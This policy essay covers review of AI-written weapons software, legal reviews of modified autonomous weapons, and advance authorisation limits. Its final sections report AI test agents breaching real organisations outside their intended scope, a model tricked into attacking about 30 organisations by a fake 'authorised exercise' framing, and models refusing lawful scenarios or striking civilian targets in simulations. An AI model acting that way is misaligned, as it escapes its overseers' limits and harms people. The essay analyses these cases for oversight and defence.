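A reviewer working eight hours a day for 11 days has 88 hours, so the job would need about 20 full-time reviewers. The rate of 300 lines an hour is an assumption close to a common rule of thumb for careful review, not a measurement from reviewing Bun. The calculation also uses the line count of the old Zig source, although a reviewer would have to check the more than a million lines that the pull request added. The table shows how much the result depends on both choices.

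| Lines read per hour | Original source, 535,496 lines | New code, taken as 1 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3,570 hours, 41 reviewers | 6,667 hours, 76 reviewers |
| 300 | 1,785 hours, 20 reviewers | 3,333 hours, 38 reviewers |
| 600 | 892 hours, 10 reviewers | 1,667 hours, 19 reviewers |

Four people, each reading 300 lines an hour for 40 hours a week, could review a million lines of code in about 21 weeks. That might be an acceptable delay for a weapon that takes years to develop. Such a review is impractical if AI rewrites the software every month, or if a unit at war needs the new version within a week.

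Sumner did not try to read all the code. In the passage Willison quotes, he says he read the outputs of the automated process for signs of trouble and had Claude change the process when he found any. He still made the decision to merge himself, but he based it mainly on how the program behaved. He relied heavily on a test suite with a million assertions, each checking that the program gives an expected result.

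### Alternatives to reading every line

The simplest alternative is to read only the critical parts, as Instruction 8430.01 allows. If 5% of Bun's original source were critical, one reviewer could have read those 26,775 lines in about 89 hours, or roughly 11 working days, and kept pace with the port.

Ordinary code can affect critical code. A weapon may use the same routine to convert map coordinates for the operator's display and for its own boundary check. If a team classifies the routine as display software, an AI could change it without human review and introduce an error that moves the boundary by a kilometre. The instruction's preference for modular software helps because engineers can more easily see which parts depend on each other. A person still has to decide which code is critical and revisit that decision when the software changes.

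Formal proof offers much stronger assurance for a narrower set of functions. Engineers write a requirement in mathematical form, such as "the weapon never receives permission to fire when its calculated position is outside the boundary". A program then checks a proof that the code meets the requirement for every possible input. The checker rejects any proof with a gap, so it does not matter whether a person or an AI wrote the code or the proof. A reviewer could read one page of requirements instead of 10,000 lines of code.

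But a proof shows only that the code meets the requirement as written. The boundary proof assumes that the calculated position is correct, but jamming can make it wrong. Nobody can write an equally exact requirement that image recognition software must never classify a farmer as a soldier, because the difference has no mathematical definition. People therefore have to decide which properties matter and which assumptions are safe. Code.mil's draft guidance would require formal methods for weapons software, which is realistic for a boundary check or a timer but much less so for image recognition.

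Automated tests cover more kinds of behaviour than proofs but check only the cases that someone has chosen. Bun suited such tests unusually well because the new version had to do what the old one already did. A new weapon has no earlier version to compare with, so its testers must decide, for example, what the munition should do when it detects people 49 metres from a radar but its sensor is accurate only to within five metres.

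An AI that writes both the code and its tests may misinterpret a requirement the same way in both. If the code wrongly measures a 50-metre distance from the munition, the test may confirm that error. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, written for Pentagon software teams, warns that people cannot give meaningful assurance by looking through hundreds of AI-generated tests. One measure it recommends comes from mutation testing, in which engineers deliberately put faults into the code and count how many the tests detect. Someone who understands the mission should still write the tests for the most dangerous situations.

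AI reviewers can read every line, and developers use them widely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Interviews suggested that developers may have turned to AI review because the number of pull requests was rising.

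An automated Claude reviewer reads all proposed changes to Anthropic's code, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, according to a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian. Those bugs had got past the checks Anthropic used at the time, so an AI reviewer seems to be a useful addition. The result does not show that the AI could replace human reviewers, because the sample leaves out any bugs that people caught and the AI would have missed.

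The AI that wrote the code and the AI that reviews it may also miss the same flaws, particularly if they are copies of one model. A clean report from an AI reviewer can encourage the automation bias that affects people who approve targets. A person still has to decide which warnings to act on, which changes a human should read anyway, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Code.mil recommends having an AI check code before a person approves it. Its guidance defines six levels of permission that a team can give an AI for a task, from 0, where the AI only offers advice, to 5, where it merges and deploys changes by itself. At level 4, the AI may open a pull request, but a person decides whether to merge it. Code.mil advises against level 5 in most settings. For work with data above the least sensitive category, it recommends starting at level 0 or 1, where a person applies every change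 by hand.

Working at those levels would keep AI's output close to what people can handle, but would sacrifice much of its speed. The guidance tells teams working at higher levels to compare the amount of review with the amount of AI output. It warns that if reviewers cannot keep up, the human in the loop provides "compliance theater, not assurance".

### Approval without understanding

The Pentagon has already had a system in which people approved technical work they did not understand, though it did not involve AI. In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Pentagon rules barred foreigners from accessing its most sensitive data, so Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", entered the engineers' commands for them.

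An engineer would briefly describe a task, such as updating a firewall, and send the commands. The escort would paste them into the government's system after limited inspection. One contractor advertised the escort job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. It required a security clearance but listed technical skills only as "highly preferred". Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. One escort said, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

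Microsoft told ProPublica that escorts received training on protecting data and preventing harm, and that it had a separate internal process for reviewing requests. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort provided "a recording and a witness". Both are useful, and no public evidence shows that an engineer used the arrangement to attack the government. But Erickson also said escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. Escorts could have refused a command, but they had little basis for deciding which ones to refuse.

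In July 2025, Microsoft announced that it would stop using China-based engineers to patch Defense Department systems, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025). The Pentagon then changed its rules so that escorts "must be technically qualified" in the code or system concerned, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Federal guidelines for on-site maintenance had already called for technically qualified escorts before Microsoft set up its system. Instruction 8430.01 does not set the same requirement for a person who approves AI-written code.

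Code written by an AI model can be hostile even though the model, unlike those engineers, is not subject to Chinese law. Code.mil warns that attackers can redirect an AI agent by hiding instructions in the files it reads. An approver who cannot follow the code would be no better able than an escort to notice that it was hostile.

The Cipher Brief essay treats the escorts as a preview of human approval at machine speed. It argues that when operators cannot check a machine's decisions, more responsibility moves to the developers, testers and commanders who set its limits. That is reasonable as long as those people understand what they approved. A developer who merges AI-written targeting code they cannot follow is in the same position as the escorts.

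Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors would pick a piece of work and have the people responsible explain it without help from AI. The team as a whole would need to thoroughly understand the work's design and how the code behaves, but nobody would have to explain every number inside a neural network. If the team failed, work on that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until the team had fixed the problem.

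The audits were designed for companies that build advanced AI, but weapons programmes could use them too. An auditor might ask the munition's developers where the software measures the 50 metres from and what happens if the sensor fails. A developer who had only glanced at the rewrite would struggle to answer, but one who had studied it properly before approving it could answer without having read every line of the display software. Because auditors would check only a sample of the work, the cost would grow much more slowly than the amount of code.

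The audits could still miss a fault in work that nobody sampled, and a team might prepare for the interview only after approving the code. They would also need auditors who understand both the software and the weapon. The power to stop a release would be the hardest part to keep in wartime, because a commander whose drones had stopped working under new jamming would want the update that night, whether or not its developers could explain it.

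## When changed software needs a new legal review

An engineer who approves an update the night before a mission has decided that the software works. Instruction 8430.01 may require that approval if an AI wrote the change. Separate legal and policy reviews address whether the law still permits using the weapon and whether the officials who approved the old version would accept the new one. The American legal review dates from the 1970s, when weapons rarely changed much after leaving the factory.

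### What the lawyers ask

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review a weapon when studying, developing, acquiring or adopting it, but lets the state choose the reviewers and procedure. The United States is not a party to the protocol but has reviewed weapons since 1974. According to the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), the Pentagon holds that customary law, the unwritten law that arises from states' practice, does not require these reviews. The ICRC says the duty arguably binds every state. If the Pentagon is right, it could shorten or drop its reviews without breaking international law, as long as the weapons themselves stayed lawful.

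The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes the US Army's legal review process. Lawyers in a central office, the National Security Law Division, ask whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, they examine how the Army plans to use it and may recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement. Army rules call for a review early in research and development and require a final one before fielding.

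These questions suit a weapon that stays the same. A lawyer who has reviewed one artillery shell has in effect reviewed every shell of that design. But whether a drone with target-recognition software is indiscriminate depends on how well the software tells a tank from a tractor, and retraining can change that quickly. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, note that small changes to a model's data or training can change its behaviour significantly, often in ways that are hard to follow. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing military AI, notes that repeated training on the same data can produce different models. A reviewer therefore can't judge how much the weapon's behaviour has changed from the size of a software change.

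American rules cover modified weapons. Under Army policy, a substantial change to a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion. This standard can miss software errors, which nobody intends or anticipates. If developers retrain a drone to hit the same tanks and it also starts attacking tractors, its intended use has not changed, and nobody will anticipate the new effect until someone tests for it.

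### What ends a senior approval

Most autonomous weapons also need the two rounds of senior approval under Directive 3000.09, one before formal development and one before fielding. In smaller programmes, formal development begins after engineers have completed a preliminary design, so officials in the first round can judge only that design and the plans for testing it. In the second round, they can review test results.

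The Department of Defense requires both approvals again for a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version and the difference takes the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. An approval for attacks on "military vehicles" therefore leaves more room for later changes than one for attacks on tanks.

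The directive does not define "substantially" or name anyone to decide whether a change qualifies. A military service can ask a Pentagon working group for advice on whether a weapon needs the senior review, but a service that is confident its update is minor may not ask.

Smaller changes still need tests to confirm that they have not degraded critical safety features. The directive also implies that weapons will change often, since it requires the officials to verify before fielding that engineers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Engineers could therefore have a fix ready within a day and still be unsure whether it needs approval from three officials in Washington.

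### Three updates to one munition

Suppose the officials have approved a loitering munition that searches open country for tanks and attacks them.

The munition's engineers discover that its position estimate drifts by 300 metres after it loses the satellite signal, and they correct the calculation. This update makes the weapon do what the officials approved, so it should not need a new senior review or legal opinion. The engineers should still test the boundary check, which relies on the same estimate. If they instead make the munition navigate by comparing camera images with a map, they have probably added a new operating state, and the directive requires further testing of that state. A new senior review would be more likely if commanders then wanted to use the munition in places where jamming had previously made it useless.

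Retraining the target classifier is harder to categorise. The Lieber Institute post on the tactical edge describes a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and a munition's software stops recognising them. Engineers then retrain the software on pictures of tanks with tyres. The intended targets are the same, but the enemy's countermeasures have changed. The algorithm has arguably changed too. Its code is the same, but retraining altered the stored numbers that determine what the munition attacks.

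Test results would be more useful than that argument. Suppose the old classifier mistook one tractor in 100 for a tank, and the new one mistakes six in 100 because it has learned to associate large tyres with tanks. Lawyers should review the weapon again, even though its intended use is unchanged. If the rate is still one in 100, the update has mostly restored an ability the officials had already approved, and repeating the senior review would achieve little.

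Finally, a commander asks to add fuel trucks as a target class by morning. This changes the intended targets, so the munition needs both senior approvals again unless the earlier approval included such trucks. It also needs a new legal opinion, because its intended use has changed. An army's fuel truck may look just like a civilian one, so the lawyers would have to ask how the munition could tell them apart.

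The deputy secretary of defense could waive the senior review if the need were urgent. But the waiver clause doesn't cover the legal review of modifications, which a separate paragraph requires, so a lawyer would still have to examine the change that night. Mislabeled training data can also add a target class, less visibly. If a contractor labels pictures of armoured ambulances as "tanks", the munition attacks more kinds of vehicles even though its official target list stays the same.

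### Ten-day reviews and weekly updates

On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. It calls for legal reviews "generally within 10 days" of the reviewers receiving the necessary information, according to the Pentagon announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That is a tight deadline for a lawyer, but software that changes every week could change again before the review is finished.

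If a company releases a version every seven days and one legal team reviews each in turn, the opinion on version 1 arrives on day 10, three days after version 2 came out. The team then falls further behind with every release. For version n, the time from release to opinion is:

delay = 10n − 7(n − 1) = 3n + 7 days

The tenth version reaches soldiers 37 days after its release, and the fifty-second, about a year later, takes 163 days. A second team would stop the backlog from growing. Each version would then reach soldiers 10 days after its release, so their software would always be between 10 and 17 days old. They might accept that for a routine improvement, but the symposium's tyre scenario could require an update within hours.

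Testing adds to the delay, because lawyers need the results before their 10 days begin. Wood and Hamilton note that testing can take longer than a supplier needs to develop the next version. If testing took three weeks, the legal opinion would arrive on day 31, when four newer versions would already exist.

Lawyers could avoid reviewing each release separately by reviewing a range of versions at once. Suppose they spent 30 days working out which changes they would accept, and their opinion then covered six months of weekly releases. They would do 30 days of work instead of 260 (10 days for each of 26 releases), and engineers would only have to show that each release stayed within the range.

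### The counter-drone memo and its correction

The memo shortens reviews mainly by having approvers reuse earlier ones. According to ExecutiveGov, approvers must use test results and clearances from other services or agencies to speed up their own decisions. They must also issue interim or conditional approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review.

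If a system has passed a safety review in one configuration and for one use, a service may repeat that review only when a significant change has introduced a new danger. Strictly, every software update creates a new configuration, but an official in a hurry might treat a small update as leaving the configuration unchanged. Finding out whether an update introduces a new danger may also require the tests that the official hoped to avoid.

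The memo puts more pressure on officials who refuse than on those who approve. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that reviewers must treat delay as an operational risk. A refusal requires a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The announced terms do not require an explanation for an approval, so a lawyer who has doubts on the ninth day has a reason not to raise them.

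There is a fair case for hurrying, since drones already fly over American bases and jammers cannot protect those bases until they are in place. The memo leaves the rules for operational use unchanged and does not authorise anyone to break the law. But many counter-drone weapons, including jammers and supervised guns that defend bases, are already exempt from the senior review, so the legal and safety reviews that the memo shortens are among the main checks left on them.

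Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. It removes a deputy general counsel who was to coordinate legal support for drone programmes, and a line saying that lawyer would help coordinate a fielding review (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Military departments and agencies will now send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force, whose job is to get these weapons into use quickly. Vincent mentions no change to the 10-day target.

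### Continuous review

Wood and Hamilton would start the review earlier rather than shorten it. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to comment on a weapon while engineers are still designing it. If lawyers first see a weapon when it is ready to deploy, any defect they find may force engineers to rework every version built on it. An adviser who asks in the first month how the munition will distinguish fuel trucks can prevent a year of wasted work. Legal reviewers, senior reviewers and testers could also use the same evidence.

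The advisers would give input at the company's discretion and would add no oversight. Companies would be more likely to accept them for that reason, but could also ignore unwelcome advice. An adviser who has helped shape a weapon for two years may also find it hard to judge it impartially. Both problems are manageable if someone else signs the final opinion and can read the adviser's earlier comments, although companies may speak less freely to an adviser who keeps notes for the reviewer.

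Continuous review also needs continuous testing. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of companies that develop complex products quickly. Those companies involve testers early and test repeatedly. The Pentagon's policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted these practices, though its policies for software and urgent purchases included some.

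### Local lawyers and permitted changes

Both Lieber Institute posts propose moving some reviews from the Pentagon to military lawyers closer to the fighting. In one version, the central office reviews a base system, and theatre-level lawyers, who advise the command for a whole region, review later modifications. A lawyer in the region can see the tyres on the tanks and talk to the soldiers who need the update, but may know little about machine learning and may work for the commander who is demanding the update. Two theatres might also reach opposite conclusions about the same classifier. *Unleashing Drone Dominance* proposes that the central reviewers help local lawyers keep decisions consistent, which would help as long as waiting for those reviewers did not delay the process.

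The post on the tactical edge also recommends that the Army define a "substantial" modification more strictly, and raises the question of when retraining should count as one. A measured limit could settle this. The Pentagon's testing manual already directs programme managers to set criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding, and the results of those tests could trigger a legal review.

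For the tank-hunting munition, lawyers might accept any retrained classifier that mistakes fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting through n test images without a mistake would be:

P(no mistakes) = 0.99^n

A version that makes mistakes on 1% of images has about a 5% chance of making none on a test of 300, so a version that passes such a test without a mistake has probably met a 1% limit. Showing an error rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 images. Computers can run such a test in an evening once someone has collected the images.

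The calculation assumes that the images resemble what the munition will encounter. Test results on tractors in summer fields are a poor guide to how the software will handle tractors under snow. Developers who know the test images can also, deliberately or not, tune the software to pass. To prevent this, the Department of Defense manual has testers keep a separate set of images that developers never see and add to it over time. But the manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so weapons that rely on either would need other test procedures.

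Small changes can add up too. If each version is allowed to be half a percentage point worse than the last, ten acceptable updates could raise the error rate from 1% to 6%. Engineers should therefore compare every version with the one the lawyers reviewed.

Some urgent updates will fall outside the range that lawyers approved months earlier, because the enemy will not keep its tricks within that range. The unit would then have to keep the old version or, if the munition allows it, have an operator approve each target until the review is finished. Either option reduces military effectiveness somewhat. If the range were wide enough to avoid that loss altogether, the lawyers would know very little about what they were approving.

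### Whether anyone watches after deployment

A limit on errors works only if someone keeps measuring them, because the environment can change even when the software doesn't. For example, the enemy might start driving captured farm vehicles. The senior review before fielding therefore covers monitoring as well as test results.

In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the Pentagon applies its guidance on responsible AI. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including automatic target recognition. Three of the ten officials who answered said they "don't know" whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, which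 come from a 2021 memo and are not binding.

Ten selected projects out of the 378 that the Pentagon had reported by February cannot show how common these problems are. Some of the ten were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know how monitoring will work, and not all were weapons. Six officials also said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, but a team that has found no risks in a military AI system may not have looked for them. The uncertainty about monitoring is more troubling, because engineers need to plan early for the data that a deployed system will record and send back.

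The Pentagon also has few people to help these teams. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to resolve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during the office's reorganisation.

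## Human authority given in advance instead of case by case

Lawyers and senior officials decide whether an armed force may use a weapon at all. Under advance authorisation, a commander then decides what the weapon may attack in a particular operation, and where, by setting the system's operating limits beforehand.

A commander who authorizes strikes in advance can spend an afternoon on the decision, consult a lawyer and study recent photographs, but has to judge strikes on targets that nobody has seen yet.

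### Orders to soldiers and orders to machines

Armies already control much of their use of force through rules and orders issued beforehand. Rules of engagement set out when and how soldiers may use force. For example, they might allow a sentry to fire at a car that speeds towards the gate and ignores a warning shot. Orders assign a task to a particular unit. Many Western armies follow a philosophy called mission command, in which the commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate works out the method. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, trace mission command to the Prussian army and cite the Australian military's short version, "what not how".

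An advance authorisation resembles both, except that a machine has no discretion once the conditions for firing are met. A sentry who has permission to fire still decides whether to fire. He may hold back because he sees that the driver is a terrified teenager, and a court can try him if he shoots someone he knows to be harmless. For a machine, permission to fire works as an instruction to fire, so the commander has to write in the exceptions that a sentry would have supplied.

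### Two sample authorisations

Suppose a battery with jammers, interceptor drones and a gun defends an airbase beside a village. Its commander might sign the following authorisation, in which all the numbers are invented:

- Targets: drones with a wingspan under four metres that fly towards the base without sending the friendly identification signal. The battery may never engage an aircraft large enough to carry a person.
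- Area: the airspace within three kilometres of the runway and below 500 metres, except over the village.
- Hours: 20:00 to 06:00, when the base flies no drones of its own.
- Permitted effects: jamming first, then interceptor drones. The gun may fire only in directions where its shells would land on empty ground.
- Stopping conditions: the battery goes back to individual approval if a friendly aircraft enters the area, the identification equipment fails, the supervisor's cable link drops, or the battery has engaged 30 targets.
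- Expiry: 06:00 on the third morning, or as soon as anyone changes the software.

The exception for the village leaves attackers a safer route to the base. The commander has accepted that risk to keep wreckage from falling on houses, and the law expects a person to make that kind of choice. A courier drone carrying blood to the village clinic would still meet the description of a target if it crossed the wrong field, so the commander should also ask the clinic when the drone flies.

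The limit is 30 targets because a higher count would probably mean that the software was firing at birds. But an enemy who learned the limit could send 30 cheap decoys before the real attack. The battery therefore returns to individual approval after 30 targets instead of switching itself off, and the commander has good reason to keep the number secret.

A cyber-defence agent, an AI program that watches a headquarters' network and acts against intruders, needs different limits:

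- Targets: computers and user accounts on a list that the headquarters maintains, excluding the servers for its hospital and air traffic control.
- Area: the headquarters' own network. The agent may not connect to, scan or log in to any machine outside it.
- Hours: day and night.
- Permitted effects: disconnecting a computer, suspending an account or blocking an outside address, each for at most an hour. The agent may not delete files, install software or change its own permissions.
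- Stopping conditions: the agent calls an analyst and takes no new action once it has 20 computers offline, if it cannot record what it does, or if analysts have reversed three of its actions in a day.
- Expiry: after 30 days, or when the supplier changes the model.

The agent can work around the clock for a month because the headquarters knows every machine it owns and can undo nearly every effect on the list. An innocent user taken offline for an hour loses some work, whereas nobody can undo a shot. The agent may not touch outside machines, so any operation against a foreign server is left to an officer with delegated authority for it.

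### Who would have to do what

Writers who favour authority in advance disagree about who should do most of the work. Hepworth and colleagues want "meaningful human command" to replace "meaningful human control". They credit the term to Kate Devitt, who in 2023 proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients record their treatment wishes in case they later cannot speak for themselves. In Hepworth and colleagues' version, the commander gives a machine its purpose and limits in ordinary language, as to a human subordinate. The machine then plans the task and may pass parts of it to other machines. Designers would have to build the commander's legal and ethical constraints into the machine's choices, and commanders would have to train with the machine until they knew what it could not do.

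They accept that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, since a machine trusts nobody. They think commander's intent, mission orders and a bounded form of initiative do carry over, whereas a 2020 assessment had answered "yes and no" to all three. Much of their case for changing those answers to "yes" comes from a fictional story about an uncrewed vehicle, which illustrates the idea but is not evidence that a real machine could do the same.

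Just Security divides responsibility for judgment among developers, commanders and operators, and recommends that states specify who exercises it and when. In the airbase example, developers would determine how well the battery distinguishes drones from birds, the commander would set the boundary around the village, and the operator would watch for anything unusual and break off an attack if necessary. Commanders would not have to write code, just as they need not know the physics of a bomb, but specialists would have to tell them how the system fails.

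The most detailed demands on the armed forces come from Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College. He complains that Directive 3000.09 uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without telling commanders what they must do before they launch an autonomous weapon. His answer has four parts:

- Certification: the Pentagon names an organisation to own doctrine and training for these weapons, and operators earn a formal qualification.
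- Authority: written policy states which commanders may release which weapon. A division might control weapons that hunt deep in enemy territory, and a battalion less controversial ones.
- Restrictions: staffs complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
- Accountability: units report and investigate unintended attacks, and the results go into a shared database like the one for aviation accidents.

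Under this scheme, a legal planning process by trained and certified staff would count as "appropriate" judgment. This standard is much clearer than the directive, but it tests procedure, so certified staff could complete the whole checklist using a map that was ten years out of date.

Burak Oktenli's proposal for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, puts the burden on the engineers and the offices that buy weapons. He argues that American policy requires human judgment without providing a mechanism to make a machine wait for it. He would add a separate component between the AI and its weapon or network connection to check each action against the commander's authorisation and block any action not covered. Before a grave action, the system would pause for a set time and abort if nobody had authorised it. It would need a person's consent more often as the stakes rose.

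Aborting by default suits a munition searching for trucks, because the attack can usually wait. It suits the airbase battery less well, because holding fire for lack of permission lets the drone through. The commander would have to load the permission beforehand, and the component would then only confirm that the drone was inside the limits.

### Whether a commander can foresee the situations

Each of these schemes keeps a person in charge only if four premises hold. The commander must be able to foresee the situations the system will face, someone must be able to write the limits precisely, the system must stay within them, and steps that are harmless individually must not add up to a forbidden effect.

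Nobody can foresee everything, and Just Security concedes that no test programme predicts every outcome against an enemy who adapts. But a commander does not need to know which tractor will cross which field. It may be enough to know roughly how often the weapon will meet something that it could mistake for a target, and how often it will make that mistake:

expected wrong strikes = look-alikes per km² per hour × area × hours × error rate

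The limits a commander sets on a munition's search area and time affect how often it makes a wrong strike, even when the software is the same. Suppose one civilian vehicle resembling a tank enters each square kilometre every 20 hours, and the software mistakes 1% of such vehicles for tanks. A munition that searches one square kilometre for half an hour will make a wrong strike about once in 4,000 missions. If it searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, it will make a wrong strike about once in ten missions.

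American experience fits this pattern. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army fired artillery shells whose submunitions each scanned a patch of ground about 150 metres across and attacked any armoured vehicle they found. The shells destroyed nearly 50 vehicles, according to Deveraux. A ten-kilometre square is more than 5,000 times as large as one of those patches. The Pentagon also developed and successfully tested a small munition that could search a much wider area by itself, but never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, explained that Pentagon leaders feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area or mission length grew.

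Nobody knows how often some surprises will happen, such as two governments agreeing a ceasefire at midnight or refugees taking a road that only soldiers used the day before. Giving the authority a short expiry limits the damage, and so does listing what the system may attack and forbidding everything else. Deveraux prefers a list of forbidden actions that leaves commanders free to judge the rest, because permitting only easily recognised targets such as tracked vehicles would make the weapons less useful. He is right that they would be less useful, but a list of permitted targets protects refugees on tractors even if the commander never thought of them, which a list of forbidden actions would not do.

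### Whether anyone can write the limits precisely

An engineer can code a commander's limits on area, time or number of shots without losing any of their meaning. The most important limits usually concern what counts as a target, and these are much harder to code without losing meaning.

One of Deveraux's hypothetical missions has loitering munitions watch an enemy supply road and attack if they detect three or more vehicles together or a bulk fuel carrier. The rule is precise, but three buses full of evacuees would also satisfy it. In another mission, the weapon looks for tents that give off strong radio emissions, because a command post does, but a field hospital might too. In both cases, the software could follow its instructions exactly and attack people the commander never meant to harm.

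A commander could instead write "enemy supply convoys only", which excludes the buses but leaves the machine to determine what counts as an enemy convoy. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University whom Deveraux quotes, argues that telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones is "a matter of context, and often of political context". Deveraux replies that software could learn the typical signs of a fighter, such as a weapon and an enemy uniform, and that commanders need not send autonomous weapons against people at all. The second reply is stronger, since Sparrow himself accepts that machines could recognise surrender fairly reliably in some kinds of warfare, and that the problem seldom arises in some roles.

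Orders in ordinary language bring a further difficulty, which a story told by Hepworth and colleagues shows, perhaps better than they intended. An uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to favour concealment over speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, learns that the message was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

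Hepworth and colleagues call the detour "originally unapproved" and present it as good initiative. But the order required the vehicle only to notify the commander, not to wait for an answer, so it is unclear whether 5% was a limit or only a reporting threshold. The choice was sensible for an ambulance, because waiting might have killed the patient. If a weapon also crossed its limits whenever it lost contact, an enemy could remove those limits by jamming its communications. Whoever writes an authorisation has to say for each limit whether the system may cross it when nobody answers.

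### Whether systems keep to their limits

Older weapons mostly follow fixed rules, so testers can check whether a gun stops firing at the edge of its sector. It is harder to establish that a language model will stay within limits set in advance. Armed forces are adopting language models for planning and battle management, and researchers have begun to test how these models handle the law of war.

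*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. The test mainly measures whether a model knows the rules. One question concerns the paperwork for officers' financial disclosures. Another describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions, so the model does not have to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

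*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing behaviour. Nine models recommended a course of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with legal constraints such as human shields or a protected site near the target. Three leading commercial models complied with 85% to 92% of the constraints. Three models small enough to run on a laptop or a vehicle without a network connection complied with 31% to 38.5%. Compressing these small models to 4-bit precision to save memory reduced their compliance to between 7.5% and 14.5%. Most violations seemed to happen because a model failed to notice the constraint rather than because it noticed and ignored it.

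Even 92% would be low for a system that acts many times under one authorisation. If each constraint were an independent test, the chance of complying with ten in a row would be:

0.92^10 ≈ 0.43

The weak results for small models matter on jammed battlefields, where a weapon may have to carry its model on board. But the exact figures deserve caution. Three of the tested models also acted as judges, using checklists written by legal experts, so they graded their own answers as well as those of other models. Li and colleagues also say they ran the tests in January and February 2026, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the tested models, until March.

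Models can also fail by refusing lawful tasks. The commercial models in the same study refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, even though the violence was similar. A commander would not have set these limits and might discover them only during an operation.

Longer simulations raise the possibility that models' restraint weakens over time. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises of 14 turns each, with models playing rival nations. Gemini-2.5 struck a civilian target at least once in 16.7% of runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. The average number of civilian deaths assigned to each strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These are old models, and half the available actions were strikes,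 which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The simulation also did not test whether models would obey a particular commander's limits.

Stronger evidence of agents leaving their assigned area came from AI companies' tests of their own systems in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI confirmed in a technical report in August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. No military commander had authorised these agents, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a carefully confined system would escape. But they do show that agents can leave the area where testers intend them to work, and that experienced engineers can draw the boundary wrongly.

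An enemy may also trick a model into acting as if it had permission. In an intrusion disclosed in November 2025, attackers linked to a state got a commercial model to do most of the work of attacking roughly 30 organisations by presenting it as an authorised defensive exercise. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli uses this case to argue that the decisive check should be outside the model, where arguments made to the model cannot affect it.

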